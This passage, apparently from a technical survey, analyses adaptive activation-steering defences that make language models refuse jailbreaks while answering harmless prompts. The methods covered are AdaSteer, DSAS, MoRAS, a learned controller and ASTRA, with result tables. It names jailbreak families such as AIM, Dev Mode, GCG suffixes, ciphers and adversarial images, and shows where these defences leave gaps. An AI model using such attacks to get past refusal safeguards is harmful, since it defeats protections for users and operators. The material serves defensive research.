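| Low-resource languages | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (hidden in code or tables) | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 | 0.24 |
| Jailbroken (encodings such as Base64) | −63.8 | 0.14 | −15.4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
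| GCG (optimised nonsense suffix) | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| AlpacaEval | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| OKTest | −45.6 | 0.08 | 15.0 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 | −0.24 |

\*The paper's value of −0.21 for AIM is almost certainly a misprint, because it is below the lower limit of 0.08, and AIM's average position would give a strength close to the upper limit.

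The rejection position alone can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. GCG attacks average −26, while all three harmless sets average between −41 and −51. A line that gives more steering to lower positions would steer an ordinary instruction at least as strongly as a GCG attack. The harmfulness position separates the groups much better here, with negative averages for all seven kinds of jailbreak and positive averages for all three harmless sets.

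The rejection ramp also covers only seven units, from its minimum strength at −64 to its maximum at −71, while the sets' average positions run from −26 to −75. Most of these averages are therefore close to or beyond one end of the ramp, and the largest strength is less than three times the smallest. For many prompts, this part of AdaSteer works much like a switch between a weak push and a stronger one. The compliance strength varies more, even between kinds of jailbreak, but its printed coefficients don't quite reproduce the table. The reported values for jailbreaks are about 0.07 higher than those coefficients give, and the averages for XSTest and OKTest exceed the printed upper limit of 0.25.

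### Two scores on one axis

AdaSteer appears to steer in two directions, but its printed formula for the compliance vector is

$$v_c = d_R\, d_R^{\top} d_H$$

The product $d_R^{\top} d_H$ is the dot product of the two directions, so it is a single number. If that number is $k$, then $v_c = k\,d_R$. The compliance vector is a multiple of the rejection direction, and the whole steering step reduces to

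$$h' = h + (\lambda_r + k\lambda_c)\,d_R$$

The harmfulness direction helps determine how far to push and which way, but the push itself is always along the rejection direction.

In the two-number example, suppose harmless answered prompts average (−1, 0). The harmfulness direction is then (−2, 1), and its dot product with (3, 4) is −2. The compliance vector is therefore −2 × (3, 4) = (−6, −8). It points directly away from refusal, even though the harmfulness direction does not. A compliance strength of 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the rejection strength by 0.2.

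One of Zhao and colleagues' implementation details fits this description of the vectors, though they don't describe them this way themselves. They try the compliance vector with a positive strength and reverse it if the model doesn't become more compliant. If $k$ were positive, they would need to reverse the vector because it would push toward refusal.

Because $k$ can differ from layer to layer, a given compliance strength may cancel much of the rejection push at one layer and little of it at another. Within a layer, though, AdaSteer has one signed coefficient that depends on two scores.

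In one ablation, a test that removes or changes one part of a method, Zhao and colleagues replaced the compliance vector with the reversed rejection vector. If the formula is right, this changes only how the compliance push is scaled at each layer, so the results should be similar. With the replacement, average defence success rose from 91.9% to 92.1% on Llama-3.1, fell from 91.7% to 87.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, and rose from 85.9% to 91.4% on Gemma-2-9B. Compliance on harmless prompts changed by less than four points on every model. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the lower answer quality that reversing the rejection vector is worse than using the harmfulness direction. The formula suggests a narrower explanation, that the dot product weights the layers better than a constant does.

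A more telling check comes from the version of AdaSteer without its rejection vector. On Qwen2.5, the average compliance strength is negative for several kinds of jailbreak. If the compliance vector really points away from refusal, a negative strength should push toward refusal, and the compliance term alone should stop some attacks:

| Jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B | Average $\lambda_c$ | Refused, unsteered | Refused, compliance term only |
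|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.31 | 92% | 25% |
| Low-resource languages | 0.09 | 14% | 14% |
| Jailbroken | −0.13 | 46% | 46% |
| GCG | −0.18 | 88% | 90% |
| AutoDAN | −0.22 | 47% | 73% |
| ReNeLLM | −0.48 | 3% | 51% |
| Ciphers | −0.52 | 0% | 23% |

The signs match the printed formula, since the large positive strength removed most refusals of AIM and the three most negative strengths added many. A vector in another direction could produce the same pattern if it also made the model more compliant, so the table doesn't prove that the code follows the formula. It does show that the compliance term can steer refusal by itself.

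### Results and ablations

Zhao and colleagues tested each attack on harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. Each cell below gives three percentages: average defence success over the seven kinds of jailbreak, average full compliance on XSTest and OKTest, and the win rate on AlpacaEval. A win rate of 50% means the answers were as good as the unsteered model's.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
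|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.6 / 94.4 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 95.0 / 50.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 / 50.0 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.9 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |
| No rejection vector | 39.6 / 98.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 96.6 / 48.8 | 56.6 / 88.7 / 50.0 |
| No compliance vector | 91.6 / 74.4 / 45.7 | 92.9 / 79.6 / 36.4 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 33.1 |
| Rejection vector reversed as compliance vector | 92.1 / 95.2 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 / 48.1 | 91.4 / 96.6 / 46.0 |

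The first figure for Llama-3.1 is the average of the seven results in the paper, though the paper gives that average as 38.1. One of the seven may be 45 points too high, which would exactly explain the difference. The improvement is large with either average. Defence success rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and attack and fell in the other, from 90% to 86% for GCG on Gemma-2. The unsteered models answered every cipher prompt, but with AdaSteer, defence success on these prompts reached 82% on Llama-3.1, 88% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Gemma-2.

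It also worked on other sizes of Qwen2.5, raising average defence success from 23.9% to 80.3% on the 3B model and from 59.6% to 93.7% on the 14B model. Compliance fell by less than a point on both. Answers to ordinary instructions got slightly worse, with win rates of 45.7% and 47.9%.

On Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, AdaSteer answered more harmless prompts than the unsteered model did, because its signed coefficient becomes negative for prompts that look safe. A gate that can only add refusal steering has no direct way to reduce the model's existing over-refusal. However, a scheme with two fixed strengths could also allow negative steering. Cao and colleagues' SCANS does this by adding or subtracting one vector according to a threshold.

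Removing the compliance vector shows why the second score matters. On Llama-3.1, defence success hardly changed, but compliance fell from 97.9% to 74.4%, well below the unsteered model's 94.4%. The harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest received an average rejection strength of only 0.08, the minimum, but even this caused many wrong refusals without the compliance vector to counteract it. A lower limit of zero would have avoided these refusals, but GCG attacks also get a strength of 0.08, and with AdaSteer the model refused 90% of them, up from 60%.

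By contrast, even without the compliance vector, Gemma-2 answered more XSTest and OKTest prompts than the unsteered model did. Its rejection line already gives harmless prompts negative strengths, averaging −0.020 for XSTest and −0.015 for OKTest, because these prompts lie further toward refusal than the jailbreaks do. But the win rate on ordinary instructions fell to 33.1%, so the compliance vector was still useful.

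None of the ablations replaces the ramps with steps while keeping the same vectors and scores. They support using two scores instead of one, but they can't separate the benefit of graded strength from the benefit of the second score. Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with CAST, which uses a step, but CAST also has different vectors and a different score.

### How much comes from the fit

Zhao and colleagues estimated the lines from few measurements. They used 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama-3.1, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma-2, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Safety-trained models answer few plainly harmful prompts, so such examples are scarce. But Joad and colleagues needed 32 prompts per set for the stable directions they reported, and five points are very few for estimating a line. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that so few examples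 were enough.

The validation prompts may explain it. They include four of the five most popular jailbreak templates from a public website: two versions of "Dev Mode", BetterDAN and Evil Confidant. Zhao and colleagues kept the other one, AIM, for the final test. The validation and test templates don't overlap, so this isn't a leak in the usual sense, but the researchers validated AdaSteer on successful jailbreaks, including persona prompts much like AIM, before fixing its coefficients. Ciphers and low-resource languages are better evidence that it generalises. AdvBench also supplied some of the plain harmful prompts used for the directions, so the tests mostly vary the disguise and not the kind of request.

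The grid search seems to have changed the lines a great deal, judging by the printed coefficients. Position zero is by definition the average position of the answered harmful examples. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its data, so at position zero it should give the average required strength. That strength must be positive, because the model answered all these prompts before steering. Yet the intercept for Llama-3.1 is −1.2, which would steer the model away from refusal. The intercept for Qwen2.5 is positive, but at 1.4 it is seven times the maximum strength of 0.2.

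So the final lines can't be ordinary fits to the plain harmful prompts. Their shape probably comes mostly from the validation jailbreaks, with the limits correcting strengths that would otherwise make no sense. This weakens the claim that a developer can measure the strengths ordinary harmful prompts need and extend the line to jailbreaks. It doesn't undermine the test results, because a tuned ramp can work very well.

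Qwen2.5 is the clearest case in which tuning had to make up for a weak score. Its average rejection positions range from 114 to 133 for the jailbreaks and from 122 to 133 for the harmless sets. OKTest questions get an average rejection strength of 0.16, the same as the Jailbroken attacks. The harmfulness position separates attacks from harmless prompts little better, with AIM attacks and AlpacaEval instructions both averaging 39.9.

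The Harmfulness Law is reversed on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the jailbreaks sit further in the supposedly harmless direction than the harmless prompts do, and the slope of the compliance line is −0.06 instead of positive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the poor separation and credit the good results to further tuning on the validation set. Full compliance still fell from 95.0% to 91.1%, and this was the only one of the three main models on which AdaSteer increased over-refusal.

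### Refitting on other models

*PatchBench* provides a separate test of the fitting procedure, with far more data. It uses 300 answered and 1,200 refused harmful prompts to build the rejection direction. A first pass tries a grid of rejection strengths and, for each prompt, records the smallest one that makes the model refuse. A second pass adds the compliance vector and records the smallest strength that restores an answer to each wrongly refused harmless prompt. *PatchBench* computes the compliance vector with the original formula but applies it only in the last quarter of the layers, while rejection steering starts in the middle layers.

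The fitted coefficients are:

| Model | $w_r$ | $b_r$ | $w_c$ | $b_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.00117 | 109.2 | 0.00204 | 51.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.0000554 | 1630 | −0.000136 | −633.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.000628 | 106.3 | 0.00326 | −1.624 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00110 | −75.60 | −0.000346 | −210.6 |

On three of the four models, the rejection slope is negative, as the Rejection Law predicts, but the sizes are hard to interpret. For Llama-3.1, the printed formula gives a strength of 106 at position zero and a strength of zero at a position of about 169,000. Unless the positions are enormous, nearly every prompt would hit the upper limit, so the strength would be effectively constant. The intercept column may instead list the position at which the strength becomes zero, so that $\lambda_r = w_r(q_R - b_r)$. On that reading, Llama-3.1's strength falls to zero at position 106, which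 is more plausible. *PatchBench* doesn't give the limits needed to tell which reading is correct.

On Mistral, both the rejection slope and the intercept have the opposite sign from the other models. Taken at face value, the positive slope means that prompts further from refusal need less rejection steering, which would contradict the Rejection Law. A simpler explanation is a vector that points the wrong way. If the stored steering vector is $-d_R$, then producing the same push requires a strength of $-\lambda_r$, and

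$$-\lambda_r = -w_r q_R - b_r$$

Both coefficients change sign, but the relation between position and required push stays the same. On the other reading of the intercept, a reversed direction in the score would have the same effect. A reversed vector also better explains the results on Mistral. AdaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts there from 32.2% to 77.2%, whereas a negative strength on a correctly oriented rejection vector should have lowered them. Some doubt remains because the clipping limits are missing, and clipping could have made the strengths positive.

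The compliance slopes are even less informative about the Harmfulness Law. They are negative on Gemma-3 and Mistral, but the compliance vector's orientation depends on the sign of the dot product $d_R^{\top} d_H$. If that product is positive, the vector pushes toward refusal, and a harmless prompt needs a negative strength to get an answer. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by reversing the vector when necessary, a step that *PatchBench* doesn't mention. Adding each vector at a small positive strength and counting refusals would show which way it points. The signs of the slopes can't test either law until that is known.

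## The case for using the probe's probability as the strength

AdaSteer's lines depend on measuring the strength at which a model starts to refuse each prompt. It takes less work to train a probe to recognise unwanted text and use the probe's probability as the strength, so that 0 gives no steering, 0.5 gives half and 1 gives full steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona developed this idea in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026). *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes their method, DSAS, as replacing CAST's binary gate with the output of a logistic probe.

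Their experiments test steering away from toxicity, where the model should keep writing but without insults and obscenities. Refusal steering should make the model stop helping, so the results apply to refusal only by analogy, though two other methods, MoRAS and a small controller network, apply much the same idea to refusal itself.

### How DSAS sets the strength

DSAS uses three sets of example texts:

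- The **source set** shows the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences.
- The **target set** shows the wanted behaviour, such as non-toxic sentences.
- The **control set** contains texts that steering should leave alone.

The source and target sets determine the steering, and the source and control sets train the probe. If the target is broad, like ordinary non-toxic text, it can also serve as the control set. If it is narrow, like a list of refusal phrases, the control set must be separate and much more varied, or the model may start refusing unrelated requests. A refusal version would use harmful requests as the source, refusals as the target and everyday requests as the control.

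Let $T(h)$ be the activation after full steering and $p$ the probe's probability that the text belongs with the source set. DSAS interpolates between the original activation and the steered one:

$$h' = (1-p)\,h + p\,T(h)$$

If full steering adds a vector, then $T(h) = h + \lambda v$ and the formula reduces to $h' = h + p\lambda v$. This is the ramp from the earlier examples, with $\lambda$ as the maximum strength.

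Take the activation (3, −1) again, with the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and a maximum strength of 4. The last column gives the position along the refusal direction, again counted from the average answered prompt at (1, −1). This puts the unsteered prompt at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and steering adds its strength to that:

| Probability | Strength | Steered activation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | (3.24, −0.68) | 1.6 |
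| 0.5 | 2.0 | (4.20, 0.60) | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | (5.16, 1.88) | 4.8 |

If the model refuses from position 3 upward, a probability of 0.1 leaves the decision unchanged, while 0.5 and 0.9 both produce a refusal.

There is a simple argument for this formula. Suppose the right activation is $T(h)$ if the text is toxic and $h$ if it isn't. The activation $x$ that comes closest to the right one on average, measured by the expected squared distance

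$$(1-p)\,\lVert x - h\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert x - T(h)\rVert^2,$$

is exactly the DSAS interpolation. The cost argument for a step reached a different answer because it counted the loss from the final decision, not the distance between activations. The squared-distance argument makes sense if half-steered text is about half as good as fully steered text. That is plausible for toxicity, since text can be more or less crude, but much less obviously true of refusal.

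### Training on sentences, steering tokens

DSAS has a separate probe for each layer it steers. To train each probe, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues run the source and control texts through the unsteered model and average each text's activations over its tokens. They average because the labels apply to whole sentences, and a toxic sentence may contain only one toxic word. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each average to its positions along five main directions of variation, and fit a logistic regression to the result. Finally, they merge the two steps into one set of weights, so computing each new probability takes little more than one dot product.

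The main toxicity experiments use only 32 texts per set. With so few texts and thousands of numbers per activation, a linear probe can separate its training data by chance, which is why the experiments use PCA. However, the probes showed no significant overfitting without PCA, and its clearest benefit was making training and cross-validation 57 times faster on Gemma-2-2B. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also varied the number of training samples from 4 to 512, with 100 random draws at each size. As the number of samples grew, accuracy on new texts rose and then levelled off, and results varied less between draws.

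During generation, DSAS computes a new probability for every token at every steered layer. The strength can therefore be near zero for most of a sentence and rise at an insult. Once an early layer has moved an activation away from the toxic region, the later probes tend to give it a lower probability, so the later layers steer it less. DSAS slows generation by only 2 to 6% compared with the same steering without it.

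Probes trained on sentence averages may not work as well on single tokens. To check, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied the probes to 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, the chance that a marked token scored above an unmarked one was between 0.70 and 0.76 for the three models tested. The steering therefore concentrates on the toxic words to some extent, but it also affects many others.

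### Why the maximum strength still needs tuning

The probability sets only the fraction of the maximum strength to apply, so a developer still has to choose the maximum. As with any ramp, this choice also determines the probability at which the model starts refusing. In the worked example, moving the prompt from position 1.2 to position 3 takes a strength of 1.8. The model therefore refuses at probabilities of 0.45 and above if the maximum is 4, and never refuses if the maximum is 1.5.

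The multiplier also has to be larger than it would be without DSAS. LinEAS, one of the steering methods that DSAS can scale, normally uses strengths from 0 to 1, where 1 moves the average toxic sentence to the average non-toxic one. With DSAS, strengths above 1 work better. To find out why, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared single tokens with probabilities above 0.75 to those below 0.25. In Gemma-2-2B, the two groups were on average 2.84 times as far apart as the toxic and non-toxic sentence averages, so a vector estimated from sentences is too short to move a clearly toxic token to the non-toxic group. Part of that difference comes from how the tokens were chosen, since picking them from the two extremes tends to produce a large distance. In the main experiments, the researchers tried multipliers from 0 to 10.

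Giving toxic examples more weight when training the probe also makes DSAS more aggressive, but it gave worse trade-offs between toxicity and general ability than raising the multiplier. This may be because almost all the extra steering goes to text that is probably harmless or uncertain. In an ideal logistic model, weighting toxic examples nine times as heavily multiplies the predicted odds of toxicity by nine, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Clearly toxic text gets hardly any extra steering because it was already near the maximum. Doubling the multiplier instead doubles the strength at all three probabilities.

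### What happens when the probe is uninformative

If a probe is trained on equal numbers of texts from the two sets and can't tell them apart, it gives every text a probability near 0.5, so DSAS steers every text at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the training activations. As they added more noise, the trade-off between toxicity and general ability approached that of constant steering at roughly half the strength.

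The DSAS paper presents this as an advantage, because a bad probe leaves DSAS no worse than the method it modifies. That is less reassuring for refusal. Constant steering made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of XSTest's safe prompts, and strong steering may still cause wrong refusals at half strength.

DSAS has two remedies for inaccurate probes. A developer can turn steering off at layers where the probe's cross-validated accuracy is below a chosen minimum, or multiply each layer's strength by $\max(0,\,2A-1)$, where $A$ is that accuracy. A layer at 50% accuracy then gets no steering, one at 75% gets half the usual amount, and one at 100% gets the full amount. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, scaling by accuracy gave nearly the same trade-off as ordinary DSAS but needed a larger multiplier.

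### Learning the strength and the steering together

LinEAS learns its steering at all layers at once. It scales and shifts each number in the activation so that activations from toxic texts are distributed like those from non-toxic texts. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also built an end-to-end version of DSAS that learns the gates during the same training, without toxic and non-toxic labels for the gates.

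The training objective alone gives a gate no reason ever to close. Opening it brings toxic texts closer to the target, and the objective ignores what happens to other texts. The learned strengths therefore end up close to 1 everywhere, which is just LinEAS again. To prevent this, the end-to-end version adds a penalty for changing the control texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}\to\text{target}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}$$

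The control term is the squared distance between each control text's average activations before and after steering, summed over layers and averaged over texts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12% and 14% for $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 10. At $\gamma = 50$, it rose to 23%, close to the unsteered 25.5%, because the penalty had almost stopped the steering.

In the end-to-end version, the gate's output is no longer a probability. It can even come from a function with no upper limit (a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero). Yet this version often did as well as the original, and it did better on Gemma-2-2B. The benefit seems to come from using a strength that is high on toxic text and low elsewhere, and a probability is one convenient way to get that.

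### Calibration of the probes

Since DSAS uses the probability directly as a strength, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues checked whether it was calibrated. They took 600 new comments, half of them toxic, and grouped the predictions by probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a group's predicted probability and its actual share of toxic comments:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
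|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.049 | 0.036 |

The predicted probabilities were off by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points on average. Rescaling the raw scores by a fitted constant, a standard correction, made little difference.

This is good calibration for probes trained on 64 sentences, but DSAS works in harder conditions than this check tests. The check uses sentence averages, while DSAS steers single tokens. It also pools the predictions from all layers, so overestimates in one layer can offset underestimates in another. Half the comments were toxic, as in the training data, so the probabilities would be too high for ordinary traffic, where toxic text is rarer.

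Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues say that calibration isn't required, because the probe only has to put tokens in the right order and the multiplier sets the overall size. That is true of a threshold but not quite of a ramp, where the relative sizes of the probabilities also matter. Suppose one probe gives three texts probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The order is the same, but steering is nine times as strong on the last text as on the first with one probe, and only 1.5 times as strong with the other. Changing the multiplier can't remove this difference, because it scales the steering on all three texts equally.

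### Results with and without DSAS

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied DSAS to three steering methods. CAA adds a difference in means, ITI pushes activations at right angles to a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS works as described above. For each method, they took the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without costing too much general ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic completions without and then with DSAS:

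| Steering method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

DSAS lowered the remaining toxicity in all nine cases, by 18% to 65%. It barely steers encyclopedia sentences and exam questions, so the multiplier can be set higher before perplexity and accuracy worsen.

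In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) independently tested newer models and also found that DSAS had lower perplexity than constant steering at matched toxicity. Within a fixed limit on lost ability, DSAS cut toxicity from 6.5% to 3.5% on Gemma-3-4B and from 6.4% to 4.1% on Qwen-3-1.7B. CAST's on-off gate came close to DSAS on Gemma and did better on Qwen.

These comparisons show that steering some texts more than others helps. They don't show that the strength has to be graded, because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues never replaced the probability with an on-off switch while keeping the same probes and vectors. Wikipedia and MMLU also contain little that resembles toxic text, so a switch would probably have left them unsteered too.

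The closest the DSAS experiments come to refusal is a demonstration in which the forbidden topic is bananas. The source set has 32 sentences about bananas, the target set has 32 refusals, and the control set has sentences of similar form on other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the three methods with DSAS produced continuations about cheese, about apples and pears, and, incoherently, about numbered files. They barely changed a story about an old man in a forest. The probes detected the topic, but none of the continuations is a refusal, even though refusals were the target.

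### Risk scores for prompts with images

Models that accept images are often easier to jailbreak, because a harmless question such as how to make the item in a picture becomes harmful when the picture shows a bomb. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, scale refusal steering by a risk score for such prompts. Their method, MoRAS, works in three stages:

1. The model writes a one-sentence description of the image. MoRAS adds it to the question, along with an instruction to refuse anything unsafe.
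2. The model generates three tokens in reply. MoRAS measures how similar their probabilities are to those at the start of typical refusals, which come from 50 plainly harmful text prompts, and converts this similarity $S$ into a risk score $r$.
3. The model answers the original question, without the added text, while MoRAS steers the first three tokens at strength $r$.

The risk score is an S-curve:

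$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(S - S_b)}}$$

The midpoint $S_b$ is the average similarity over 100 calibration prompts, and the steepness $\alpha$ is set so that $r$ is about 0.99 when $S = 1$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $S_b$ is 0.712 and $\alpha$ is 15.955, so $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the similarity goes from about 0.57 to 0.85. $r$ reflects how close the model comes to refusing after a warning and, unlike the output of DSAS's probes, is not a probability fitted to labels.

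The steering formula, however, has the same form as in DSAS. If $\mu$ is the average activation for typical refusals at a given token, then

$$h' = h + r(\mu - h) = (1-r)\,h + r\mu$$

At a strength of 1, MoRAS replaces the activation with that of an average refusal, $\mu$, so there is no multiplier to tune. It steers the last layer, from which the model computes the scores of possible next tokens. Those scores shift in proportion to $r$, but the top-scoring token changes at a single value of $r$. If "I'm sorry" trails the helpful opening by 4 points before steering and leads by 6 at $\mu$, it takes the lead at $r = 0.4$. If it trails by 9 before steering and still leads by 6 at $\mu$, it takes the lead at $r = 0.6$.

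Park and colleagues print replies at several steering strengths. On four models, refusal of one harmful request began at strengths between 0.2 and 0.6. A harmless question about whether a cat or a dog was larger drew its first clear refusal at 0.6 or 0.8. Near the strength where the model switched from answering to refusing, the openings of the two replies sometimes ran together, as in "It'm difficult" and "As'm sorry". These are only two prompts, but they suggest that an intermediate strength in MoRAS mostly selects either an answer or a refusal.

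Park and colleagues also replaced the risk score with a constant for every prompt on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack column below averages their five jailbreak benchmarks, and the other two measure general ability:

| Strength | Attack success | MM-Vet score | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 48.3% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 | 39.3% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.8% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
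| Risk score | 6.7% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

No constant strength does well at both stopping attacks and keeping the model useful. At 0.75 the model stops more attacks than with the risk score, but it becomes almost useless. As with DSAS, the ablation compares a variable strength only with constant ones. It leaves out the obvious alternative, an on-off rule that applies a strength of 0.75 to prompts scoring above 0.5 and zero to the rest. Because the replies switch so sharply, that rule might work as well as the variable strength.

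Some of the gain also comes from the formula rather than the score. With the same risk scores and harmful prompts, replacing $\mu - h$ with an ordinary difference in means, a fixed vector that stays the same however far an activation still has to move, raised average attack success from 6.7% to 16.7%. On harmless prompts that look harmful, MoRAS raised refusals from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on the hard part of OR-Bench.

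*Dr. No* (2026) uses a similar score to make vision-language models decline questions they can't answer. It averages the activations of a few features linked to abstaining, passes the average through a sigmoid, and multiplies the steering vector by the result. A developer can also set a minimum strength so that every question gets at least a little steering.

### A controller that predicts the strength

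Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, train a small neural network to set the strength of refusal steering. This controller takes the activations at the last prompt token from the final third of the layers. It outputs one overall strength $s$ for the prompt and a weight $w_l$ between 0 and 1 for each layer $l$. The steering at that layer is

$$h' = h + s\,w_l\,\alpha\,v$$

with a global factor $\alpha$ of 2. The refusal vector $v$ comes from the model's output vocabulary and is the difference between the average vectors for refusing phrases, such as "I cannot", and for helpful ones, such as "Sure".

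The controller predicts a strength, but its training data contain no measured strengths. The target is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, and training minimises the squared error. For a group of prompts that give the controller the same input, the best output is therefore the share that are harmful. If seven in ten are harmful, the error $7(s-1)^2 + 3s^2$ is smallest at $s = 0.7$. The controller is in effect another harmfulness probe, and its strength is an estimated probability.

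Without changing the models' weights, it greatly increased refusals. These are the percentages of prompts refused before and after steering:

| Model | Toxic user prompts (ToxicChat) | Jailbreaks from the web | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 → 93.0 | 12.2 → 78.9 | 91.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 91.1 → 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 → 95.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 | 10.2 → 98.2 |

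Win rates on AlpacaEval stayed within one percentage point of 50% on all three models, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 60.8% on Llama-3.1 and from 57.1% to 54.2% on Mistral.

The layer weights are harder to explain. The printed training objective contains only $s$, so training on it never directly adjusts the part of the network that produces the weights. Hegazy and colleagues argue that this part still learns indirectly, through a hidden layer it shares with $s$. The average weight was 0.509, about what an untrained output would give, yet setting every weight to 0.5 cut refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8%. Either the code trains the weights in a way the formula omits, or the pattern of weights happened to suit the model.

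Hegazy and colleagues also varied the global factor on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Global factor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat refused | 45.2% | 68.7% | 93.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Jailbreaks refused | 28.4% | 52.1% | 78.9% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 49.9% | 49.7% | 49.8% | 45.2% | 42.1% |

Raising the factor above 2 hardly increases refusals but makes answers to ordinary instructions worse, probably because ordinary prompts get small strengths instead of exactly zero, and a larger factor magnifies them. An on-off gate that stayed off for these prompts would avoid this problem.

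The same table shows roughly how often the model refuses harmful prompts that the controller is unsure about. With the usual factor of 2, a prompt with $s = 0.5$ gets the same push as one with $s = 1$ at a factor of 1. Halving the factor from 2 to 1 lowered refusals from 93.0% to 68.7% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 52.1% on jailbreaks. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that subtly harmful prompts may get too low a strength, so that the model answers them.

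## The case for letting the activation's position set the strength without a separate gate

AdaSteer needs measured strengths to fit its ramps, and DSAS needs a probe used only to scale the steering. Other schemes calculate the steering strength directly from an activation's position, such as how far it lies along a direction or from a boundary. If harmless prompts lie where the formula gives zero, the developer doesn't have to build a detector and then set the strength separately. Not all of these schemes were developed for refusal, and one of them can't be used for it without a gate.

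### ASTRA: subtracting what an attack adds

One simple rule is to measure how far an activation points in a harmful direction and push it back in proportion. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses this rule in ASTRA, a defence for models that accept images. ASTRA mainly targets attacks that optimise small changes to an image's pixels so that the model answers harmful requests.

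To find the direction, they create 16 attack images. They hide random selections of each image's tokens 96 times and record how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure". A linear regression then identifies the 15 tokens that contribute most. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the activation for the full image and the activation with those tokens hidden. It represents what the attack adds, so subtracting it should undo the attack:

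$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h-h_0,\,v)\,\lVert h\rVert\bigr)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h_0$ is the average activation over many ordinary queries and $\alpha$ is a constant the developer tunes. ASTRA applies the formula at one layer, and only to the tokens the model generates.

Suppose the average activation $h_0$ is (1, −1) and $v$ is (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting $h_0$ from the activation (3, −1) gives (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with $v$. The original activation has length 3.16, so with $\alpha = 1$ ASTRA subtracts 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53 times $v$, and the steered activation is (0.98, 0.52). The activation (0, −1) lies on the other side of the average, so its cosine is −0.8 and ASTRA doesn't steer it. If ASTRA didn't subtract $h_0$, the cosine would be 0.6 and it would steer this activation too.

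This centring matters a great deal in practice, because activations tend to cluster far from zero, and angles measured from zero are then all much alike. The table gives attack success on Qwen2-VL for four limits on how much the attacker may change each pixel:

| Defence | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ASTRA without centring | 50.0% | 24.6% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
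| ASTRA | 6.1% | 5.0% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

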